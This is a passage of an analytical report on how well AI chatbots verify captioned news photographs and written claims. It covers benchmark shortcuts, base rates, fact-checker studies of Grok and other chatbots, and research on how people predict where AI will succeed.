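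When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the models, the caption-only model fell to 73.9 and the model with images to 72.6. Some signal remained in the words, but the images still added nothing measurable. Replacing the test images with black squares or with pictures from other items changed at most one of the 228 answers in any run.

The benchmark's design made this outcome likely. Every image appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, so a model that sees only images can do no better than chance, but the design places no such limit on a model that sees only captions. NewsCLIPpings does the reverse, pairing every caption once with a matching image and once with a mismatched one. Khatiwada recommends that future versions attach false captions to different images and give true and false captions the same style.

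The benchmark also can't show whether models do better in Nepali or in English. The test has only 34 English captions, and which language looks easier depends on the shortcut a classifier uses. A classifier based on punctuation and script scored 96.1 on the Nepali test captions and 71.5 on the English ones, but one based on word frequencies scored 63.7 and 79.0. NewsCLIPpings and COSMOS don't allow the comparison either, because both are in English.

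### Recent posts, with and without a search

Models learn most of the shortcuts described so far by training on a benchmark's own examples. A general-purpose chatbot has not had that training, but its training data may include reports of the event, or even the fact-check. *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by using 2,400 posts from X dated between January 2024 and April 2025. The training data of its main test model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, ended in October 2023.

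XFacta's 1,200 real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the *Guardian* and the BBC. Journalists or Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to posts, had flagged the 1,200 fake ones. Some fakes have a generated or altered image, some have a genuine image of another event, and some make a false claim in the text. The benchmark therefore covers more than out-of-context photographs, but the researchers give results for each type.

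They first compared ways of searching for evidence on a subset of 240 posts. The table gives the percentage of posts that GPT-4o classified correctly. The last column covers the fake posts that used a genuine image of another event.

| Evidence given to GPT-4o | All posts | Real posts | Fake posts | Image from another event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Text found by searching for the caption | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
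| Images found by searching for the caption | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Text found by searching for the image | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 |

GPT-4o caught 93.8% of the out-of-context photographs (first row), but it also rejected about half of the real posts, because it labeled most unfamiliar posts fake. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same overall accuracy without evidence, 71.7%, but it accepted 78.3% of the real posts and caught 65.0% of the fakes.

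Whether a model leans towards answering "real" or "fake" depends on the test as well as the model. In *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation*, Kheddache and Lalonde (2025) also gave GPT-4o pictures and text without a search, using a detailed prompt with six rating questions. On celebrity gossip, it recognised 96% of the real items and 39% of the fakes, the opposite of its lean on XFacta. On AMMEBA, a collection of misinformation from news sites, blogs and social media, it recognised 61% of the real items and 52% of the fakes.

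Searching for the caption gave GPT-4o the biggest overall improvement on XFacta, but made it worse at judging posts where the photograph was the problem. If a post describes a real event but shows a picture from elsewhere, the search confirms the event and finds nothing about the picture. Xiao and colleagues found that this confirmation could change a correct "fake" verdict to an incorrect "real". Searching for the image avoids the problem. The subset has only 120 fake posts, so the small differences in the last column are weak evidence.

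The best system combined the two text searches, left out unreliable websites and had the model assess each kind of evidence separately. With GPT-4o, it got 88.6% of the remaining 2,160 posts right (87.6% of the real ones and 89.6% of the fakes). Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 78.9% with the same method, and the largest open model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 81.0%. All of these models are well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than as current scores.

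Systems trained on older benchmarks did badly on XFacta. SNIFFER scored 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings but 56.1% on XFacta. This is strong evidence that much of what it learned was specific to NewsCLIPpings, although XFacta also includes kinds of fakes that SNIFFER was not trained to detect.

The researchers also ran GPT-4o on samples from older benchmarks, using a simpler method of combining the evidence. The task in these tests was always to choose between real and fake, so the VERITE figures aren't comparable with the three-way score of 52.1%.

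| Benchmark | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITE | 80.1 | 91.9 | 11.8 |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7 | 89.5 | 8.8 |
| XFacta | 70.5 | 89.5 | 19.0 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's high scores when given no evidence to memory, since its training data could have covered the older events. That is plausible for VERITE, whose false captions came from published fact-checks. On NewsCLIPpings, however, a simple classifier using only the similarity between picture and caption scored 80.7%, the same as GPT-4o, so GPT-4o may instead have detected poor matches without having memorized any of the stories.

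XFacta may also contain shortcuts. It matches real and fake posts by topic and by the look of their images, but all the real posts come from four professional newsrooms, so a model could recognise them by their writing style. A text-only baseline would show how much this helps. The posts are also no longer recent. Training data from 2025 may include reports about many of them, which would make a model's score without a search hard to interpret.

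The labels are also debatable. Some of the real posts from news organisations were illustrated with a photograph of an unrelated event. Xiao and colleagues did not count these posts as misinformation, because nobody intended to mislead, so the most careful method lost points for marking several of them as fake. But "fake" was the better answer for a user who wants to know whether the picture shows the event in the caption.

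*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions, includes newer models. However, it uses "out-of-context" to mean that the image can't answer the question, and the correct response is to decline. A model's score therefore doesn't show how well it detects false captions.

### One photograph and one caption

A benchmark score is an average over pictures that someone else selected. It is good evidence that one method beats another on those pictures, as in the comparison of GPT-4o before and after a search. But a user with a single photograph needs to know how likely the verdict on that photograph is to be right, which depends on several things the average doesn't reflect.

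A detector's score depends on the kind of falsehood it is tested on. The six-number classifier caught most true captions paired with the wrong picture but hardly any miscaptioned pictures, and a user can't tell beforehand which kind they have. XFacta searched for evidence about posts that were often months old, after journalists and other users had written about them. It excluded the websites that had supplied the labels, but other coverage remained, and a new post has little of it. The scores also count only the verdict, so a model that correctly calls a caption false gets full marks even if it gives the wrong reason or names the wrong country.

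The meaning of a verdict also depends on how many captions are false to begin with, known as the *base rate*. Benchmarks usually fix it at 50%. Let *p* be the share of captions that are false, *d* the share of false captions that the system flags, and *f* the share of true captions that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged caption really is false is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

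For GPT-4o with a search on XFacta, *d* was 89.6% and *f* was 12.4%. If these rates held for 1,000 photographs, 100 of them with false captions, the system would flag about 90 of the false captions and about 112 of the 900 true ones. Fewer than half of its warnings would be correct, even though it would judge 88% of the photographs correctly. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed shares of false captions.

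| Share of captions that are false | "False" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 45% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 89% |
| 80% | 97% | 68% |

Warnings would be less reliable without a search. GPT-4o flagged 90.8% of false captions but also 49.2% of true ones. At those rates, if 10% of captions were false, only 17% of its warnings would be correct. Its overall accuracy would be 55%, compared with 90% for a system that called every caption true.

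The share of false captions to assume depends on where the photograph comes from and why the user is asking. People may mostly ask about posts that already look suspicious, which would raise the share and make a "true" verdict less reassuring. The caption of an agency photograph on a newspaper's front page is much less likely to be false. If 1% of such captions were false, and the system made errors at the same rates as on XFacta, about 13 of every 14 warnings would be wrong. A reader who saw a chatbot reject the caption on *Libération*'s front page would therefore have had good reason to doubt the chatbot before the caption, even if the chatbot had scored nearly 90% on a benchmark.

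## Accuracy on written claims and on pictures in everyday use

Chatbots have a reputation for being good with text and bad with pictures. Benchmarks of captioned photographs can't confirm this, because every item includes a picture. Researchers and journalists have also studied the questions people ask in practice and the quality of the answers, but most of these studies tested only written claims or only pictures.

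### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected English-language posts on X that asked Grok or Perplexity to check another post between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of their preprint reports 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The latest version, from September 2026, was retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and reports 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check? True!*.

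For the latest version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker's rating 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, so Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did. In the February version, on 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. Samples this small leave an uncertainty of several percentage points, so Grok could be level with the professionals or somewhat behind them.

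Agreement with fact-checkers is also different from accuracy. In the latest version, two fact-checkers gave different ratings in 40.7% of comparisons. Even a checker that was always right would disagree with at least one of them in those cases, so it could agree with an individual fact-checker at most about 80% of the time. Grok's 57.9% should be compared with that ceiling, or with the 59.3% agreement between fact-checkers, rather than with 100%.

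The two bots often disagreed. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one answered "true" and the other "false", so at least one of them was wrong on about one post in seven. Their verdicts also affect what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

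Posts on X can contain pictures as well as text, and these overall agreement rates do not separate the two. They measure how well Grok handled the posts people asked about, which is not quite the same as how well it handles written claims alone.

### Written claims with published answers

A test on written claims alone gave worse results. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they did not have enough information. Without a search, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Random guessing would score no more than about 0.17.

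The fine rating scale explains part of this. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which an early OpenAI model got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false. A user who asks "is this true?" rarely needs to know whether a claim is "Half True" or "Mostly True".

Web search helped some models a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives GPT-4o a score of 0.27 without help. Search raised that score by 0.50, to about 0.77. In 46% of its answers with search, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim it was judging. Google's models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. Extended reasoning added only 0.06 on average.

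The researchers also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.90. They concluded that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. The result does show that access matters, but it is weak evidence about reasoning because a model could score well by copying the answer. Every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among those supplied about 98% of the time.

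Some of the written claims were about pictures or videos. One was that a video shows Elon Musk saying Oreos are "satanic", which PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire". The models received only that sentence, and a model with search could find the fact-check by searching for its words. A user who uploads a picture or clip without such a sentence gives the chatbot a harder task, because it has to work out what the upload shows before it can search.

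All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. Newer chatbots do well on many written questions, but their error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best systems chose the right answer from a list more than 90% of the time, but lost 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* failed any answer that contained a factual error, such as a wrong date. ChatGPT failed on 9% of its answers, Gemini on 25%, Claude on 41% and Grok on 43%, though many of those answers could still have been right about the main point.

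Tests built around falsehoods give different results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. Lin and Blachez reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (August 2026) that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. That fits NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states.

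The newest results, also on text, come from Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many of the answers were reliable, and on some of the more sensitive civic questions no model repeated the central misinformation about the subject. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several stated rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

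Chatbots are therefore fairly good at checking written claims when someone has already published a clear answer that a search can find. None of these tests justifies trusting their verdicts on text in general.

### What people ask about

To see what users ask Grok to verify, Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct", "factcheck this" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 queries, and they recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of those about top-level posts. A language model classified what was in dispute in the answered queries: the truth of a stated claim in 89.8%, the source of a quotation in 4.6%, and the authenticity of an image or video in 5%.

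The 5% figure for questions about pictures is probably too low. The search phrases left out "is this real" and "is this AI", which are natural questions about a photograph. The classifying model was given the text of the post, the question and Grok's reply, but not the picture, so it may have classified some photographs with false captions as stated claims. Even if the true share were three times as high, 85% of the queries would be about something else.

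This suggests that most people who judge Grok by their own questions are judging it on written claims, although Wack and Warren counted queries and did not follow individual users. If each question had a 5% chance of being about a picture's authenticity, a user who asked ten questions would have about a 60% chance of never asking about one. If Grok were, hypothetically, right about 80% of other questions and 40% of pictures, its accuracy over the whole mix would be 78%. A user who knew that overall figure would still know almost nothing about its accuracy on pictures.

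Many users have little experience to learn from. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges on X from March to May 2025 and found that 76.8% of users in the sample had called on Grok only once. Some of those users had probably asked Grok other questions outside the sample, and they may also have used other chatbots in private. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of the exchanges, while 36.6% were general requests for information, such as "Who is in this picture?" A user's view of Grok may therefore come largely from tasks other than fact-checking.

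Users also rarely find out whether a verdict on text or a picture was right. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the questioned posts ever carried a visible Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first query to Grok. Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers.

Wack and Warren asked 1,000 US adults what share of the claims put to Grok it calls true. The median answer was in the 45–54% range, close to the actual figure of 51.4% among posts that received a true or false verdict. This result doesn't measure calibration, because a system could answer "true" half the time and be wrong every time.

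The 51.4% does help estimate the base rate of false posts. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts its users doubt are false, similar to the share in most benchmarks. In a sample, Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, although two AI systems can make the same mistake. Most of these queries were about stated claims, so the share of false posts could be quite different for photographs.

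### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact has published the longest list of chatbots' mistakes with pictures that people were sharing at the time. From February 2026, its reporters asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 neutral questions that a reader might ask about the claims they were checking. They asked just before publishing each article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors.

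Of the 39 entries in Full Fact's list, 32 concern images or videos and seven concern written claims or documents. One entry can cover several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, and these errors make up one entry.

The list contains 27 visual errors from before publication. In 14 of them, at least one chatbot accepted a fake or edited image or video as real. In 12, chatbots misidentified what a picture or video showed. For example, two Gemini models and Grok said a Russian gas explosion had happened in Belfast. Only one was a false alarm, in which a chatbot called real footage AI-generated. The chatbots tested by the Tow Center raised many false alarms, but all ten photographs in that test were genuine. Fact-checkers mostly examine things that turn out to be false. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts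 from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". The chatbots would therefore have had few chances to reject a genuine picture when answering Full Fact's questions.

Full Fact's count of 32 visual errors and seven written ones doesn't measure the gap in accuracy, because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions or how many were about pictures. If it had asked 160 questions about pictures and 35 about written claims, the error rate would be 20% for both. If it had asked 100 of each, the rates would be 32% and 7%. The trial also had no set of written claims matched to the pictures for difficulty. It shows that several chatbots could be wrong about pictures in the news, but not how often, or how much worse they were with pictures than with text.

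Models often gave the right answer once Full Fact had published an article. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture was right afterwards, as were those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election victory celebration. Some models cited Full Fact's articles, much as GPT-4o had cited PolitiFact's.

Other mistakes persisted after publication. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called an AI-generated image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission real. Of the six errors that Full Fact recorded after publication, five were old mistakes about images or videos and one was a new mistake about a written claim. Grok had earlier attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the article appeared, it dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

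Besides OpenAI's point about links and Google's about outdated models, both companies said that the way Full Fact accessed the chatbots does not represent typical use. Full Fact used an application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. X did not respond about Grok.

Google's complaint about the models' age applies better to the two Gemini 2.5 models than to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which mistook a Corpus Christi procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. The objection to testing through the API is reasonable, but the consumer product is not necessarily more accurate. In the February version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through an API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did.

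### Fakes from the company's own tools

*AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes cases investigated by AFP in which a company's chatbot failed to recognise pictures made with the same company's image generator. One picture, which spread in the Philippines and had more than a million views, appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker wanted in a corruption case, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode wrongly identified the picture as real when people searching for Co asked about it. AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator.

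AFP also found that someone had used Gemini to make a picture of men marching with flags and torches during protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine photograph of the protest.

Alon Yamin, who runs the AI-detection company Copyleaks, told AFP that chatbots are trained mainly on language patterns and lack the specialised visual understanding needed to identify AI-generated images. Copyleaks sells a competing kind of tool, but the explanation is plausible. Generating a picture and judging one are different tasks, and a chatbot doesn't automatically have a record of what its developer's image generator has produced.

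AFP's cases are failures that its fact-checkers noticed, so they don't show how often such failures occur. They are consistent with DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which examined a larger set of about 130,000 posts on X about the war and found that Grok was inconsistent and struggled to authenticate AI-generated media.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

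Some chatbots did much better in Bellingcat's geolocation tests. The June 2025 round used 25 of the group's own holiday photographs, which came from every continent and included cities and remote countryside. Some had obvious clues such as signs or mountains, and others had none. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored highest, and its o3 and o4-mini also beat Google Lens, according to CJR.

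GIJN reports that Google's AI Mode came first among 24 models in the second round, two months later. It was the only model in either round to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk in a picture of a shoreline hotel with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models had chosen Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking placed the beach in France.

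GPT-5 was considerably worse at identifying where a photograph was taken than o4-mini-high, the model it replaced. For one photograph, o4-mini-high had found the exact city street, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. A user who had learned in June that ChatGPT was good at this task would have been too confident in August, since the product's name had not changed to signal the difference.

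Private holiday photographs are a good test of how well a system reads visual clues, because it can't find the original on a news site. But the results are a poor guide to how the same system will handle a viral photograph with a false caption, because nobody was trying to mislead the chatbots and the score did not depend on the date, the event or whether the picture was authentic.

### The size of the gap

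Results vary too much between tasks for a single number to describe the gap between text and pictures. The closest comparisons come from separate tests of the same product. *Althea*, a 2026 paper on an AI fact-checking tool, includes a test of ten written claims that fact-checkers had already rated, and gives results for two products that others tested on pictures.

| Product | Written claims | Pictures |
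|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 10 of 10 right in *Althea* | Just over a quarter of answers fully correct in the Tow Center test |
| Google AI Mode | 9 of 10 right in *Althea* | Best of 24 models in Bellingcat's second round, but wrong about the picture of Co |

GPT-5's results are the best evidence for a large gap. The two tests are more alike than they look, since a person could have found the answers in both with an ordinary search, by text for the claims and by image for the photographs. Ten claims is a small sample, and a system with 75% accuracy would get all ten right about 6% of the time, but even 75% is far above a quarter. Some of the remaining difference comes from the scoring, because the Tow Center required a location, a date and a photographer, while a claim needed only the correct verdict.

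In 2025, chatbots were probably much worse at identifying the full provenance of a news photograph than at checking written claims. The best chatbots were better than the standard search tool at finding where an ordinary photograph was taken, so it would be wrong to call them weak on pictures. There are many recorded failures to recognise AI-generated images, but no reliable error rate from everyday use. That task also has no close equivalent among written claims, because a claim can be true or false regardless of who or what wrote it.

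Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* notes research suggesting that Grok may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts, but strongly advises against trusting it for a single judgment on fast-moving news or images of conflict. This advice mixes the difference between text and pictures with the difference between old and new material, since breaking news is harder to check in any form. Many of the pictures that chatbots got wrong were only hours or days old, while PolitiFact's claims had been on the web for months or years. Some of the apparent weakness with pictures may therefore be a weakness with anything that nobody has written about yet.

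None of these studies tested the same system on matched written claims and pictures and scored both the same way. Full Fact put both kinds of question to the same models but published only the errors. NewsGuard has tested chatbots on written falsehoods and, separately, on AI-generated videos. No published test appears to cover how the models released in autumn 2026 handle pictures of this kind, so the gap may have narrowed. A researcher could measure the gap by presenting recent false stories to the same chatbot before any fact-check appears, each story once as a written sentence and once as a photograph with a short caption.

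## How people predict where an AI will succeed

A user who doesn't know how accurate a chatbot is with photographs still has to decide whether to ask it about one. Often the user's only evidence is how well the chatbot seems to have answered earlier questions, most of which probably weren't about photographs.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) modelled how people decide which questions to give an AI system. A user asks a question, sees the answer, adjusts a belief about how the system would do on other questions, and then sends it the ones it seems likely to get right. They use the term *human generalization function* for the step from seeing one answer to forming expectations about other questions. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but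 conclude nothing about how it would do on Japanese literature.

### Accuracy when users choose the questions

A benchmark puts the same questions to every system. Let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if system *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*(*x*) be the weight of question *x* in the benchmark. The system's accuracy is then

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

In everyday use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the system. If *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among everything they send to system *f*, its accuracy in use is

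Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Improving the system raises *t* by turning some wrong answers into right ones. It may also change *h* by encouraging people to ask about things the system still gets wrong. If the second effect is larger, accuracy in use falls, even though the new system still correctly answers every question the old one got right.

Vafa and colleagues give the example of two systems that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, so its users give it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its users may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too, in which case it will give more wrong answers than the weaker system.

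They also prove that when one system gets right everything a weaker one does, such a reversal is possible if the better system makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right. But the proof uses an extreme case, in which people ask the better system only a question it gets wrong and the weaker system only a question it gets right, so it doesn't show that reversals are common.

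The same thing could happen with pictures. Suppose System A is right on 90% of written claims and declines to judge pictures, so 90% of the answers its users get are right. System B is right on 95% of written claims and 40% of pictures. Its users have seen it do well on text, and it never declines a picture, so they send it equal numbers of both. The share of its answers that are right is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%.

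B's accuracy in use drops below A's only when more than one in eleven questions involve pictures. Wack and Warren found that 5% of fact-checking queries to Grok did. At that share, B would be right 92% of the time overall and would look better than A.

B's users aren't necessarily worse off for its lower accuracy, since B gives some correct answers about pictures and A gives none. If each right answer counts as a gain of 1, each wrong answer as a loss of *c*, and each refusal as 0, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a right answer is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The table gives the total for 100 written claims and 100 pictures.

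| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Chance of a right answer needed | System A | System B, both kinds | System B, claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 85 | 102.5 | 92.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −450 | 50 |

If wrong answers do little harm, asking B about everything is the best choice. Once a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, B's users do worse than A's if they keep asking about pictures. B's users who stop asking about pictures do better than A's at every level of harm in the table.

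### What people infer from one answer

To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues showed participants a question and asked how likely a large language model was to get it right. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 text tasks, including school subjects, law, business and logic puzzles.

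Most people did not change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random. In later rounds, the researchers therefore favoured pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, so the full dataset contains more revisions than random pairs would produce. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict from the text when people would revise their estimates. BERT predicted that seeing a chatbot correctly answer a question about a television sitcom would rarely change anyone's view of its arithmetic.

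Errors had more effect than successes. Over 10,000 random pairs, the predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. That should help users of an AI verifier learn its weaknesses, but only if they notice the errors. The survey showed participants whether each answer was right, but people who question a post on X seldom find out, so an uncorrected wrong verdict looks to them like a success.

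The researchers then compared these beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each question as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* is the user's belief that it would be right. The score is high when belief is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The weight *α* works like the cost *c* above, so each value corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence. The table gives the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for four of the models.

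| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A more accurate model's additional right answers raise people's expectations even for questions it will get wrong.

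The mechanism is plausible, but the effect is small. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to how much people would doubt those answers on average. For GPT-4's wrong answers, the estimated belief was a little over 60%, only one or two percentage points higher than for Alpaca's. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

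GPT-4's high score at 50% is also weak evidence that people can tell what it is good at. If a model was right 80% of the time, a user who knew nothing about its strengths could give every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly and score 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.572, which is about GPT-4's score.

All eight models in the study are now very old, and none of the questions included an image. Participants judged an unnamed language model, and the comparison used BERT's estimates of what people would think. The study is better evidence for how people generalize than for how much harm their generalizations cause with any current chatbot.

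### Judging AI by what people find hard

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues showed participants people's and language models' answers to questions on high-school chemistry and logic, without revealing which were which. Participants' predictions matched actual performance better when the answers came from a person. Since they didn't know who had answered, they presumably reasoned the same way about both, and that reasoning suited people better.

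In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer an explanation they call *human projection*. People treat an AI as having a single level of ability within a field, and assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for it. They therefore take a mistake on an easy task as a sign of low ability, and a success on a hard task as a sign of high ability.

One study tested how well people predict ChatGPT's performance on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved about 82% of them and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. The 911 participants who predicted its performance expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overestimating it on the easy ones and underestimating it on the hard ones. They also raised their estimates more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and lowered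 them more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that full projection leads people to use an AI for every kind of task or for none. A user who finds that an AI beats people at one of two kinds of task concludes that it has more ability than people, so it must beat them at the other kind too. Using the AI for only one kind is never a stable choice, even when that would be best. Someone who thought this way about an AI verifier could not settle on using it for written claims and checking photographs by other means.

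An experiment with 117 people showed that real users are less extreme. Participants assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether the choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems.

When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything and 55% chose the best policy. When they presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% chose the best policy. In an earlier sample of 309 people, all-or-nothing use was also lower with the black box, but the share choosing the best policy did not increase. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to participants misjudging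 which problems were hard, and they labelled the difficulty more clearly in the second sample.

So most participants in the second sample learned to divide the work, even with the human-like AI. But they had a label on every problem and feedback after every choice, and a person asking a chatbot about news photographs usually has neither.

The evidence on how people react to easy mistakes is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw it fail on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) and those who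 saw it fail on complex ones (25 cents).

This only partly contradicts human projection, because failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on harder ones. Participants also saw ten attempts and a summary of the results before bidding, while those in the mathematics study revised their predictions after a single answer. People who see an overall success rate may have less need to guess from task difficulty.

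People often predict an AI's behavior from human behavior, and more experience with chatbots may not correct this habit. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, money and fairness. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to expect it to choose as they had. Participants with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. The problems had no correct answers, so the experiment tested beliefs about the AI's preferences rather than its accuracy.

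### Accuracy that varies out of sight

Projection is a poor guide, but users have little else to go on, because a chatbot's accuracy can differ sharply between questions that look alike. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of missing information. In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task *x* between known points *u* and *v*, its expected squared error is

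*σ*²(*x*) = (*x* − *u*)(*v* − *x*) / (*v* − *u*)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. The largest error is 0.5 in a gap of length 2, and 2 in a gap of length 8. Users can't see where the known points are, so they can't tell how long a gap their question falls into.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If a bridge were safe only when the average span was under 6 metres, an engineer who counted each span once would approve a bridge that the walker should avoid. A benchmark can mislead in the same way if it gives too little weight to the areas where an AI's knowledge is sparsest.

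Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. In Gans's model, a larger AI system likewise makes smaller errors everywhere but remains just as uneven in relative terms.

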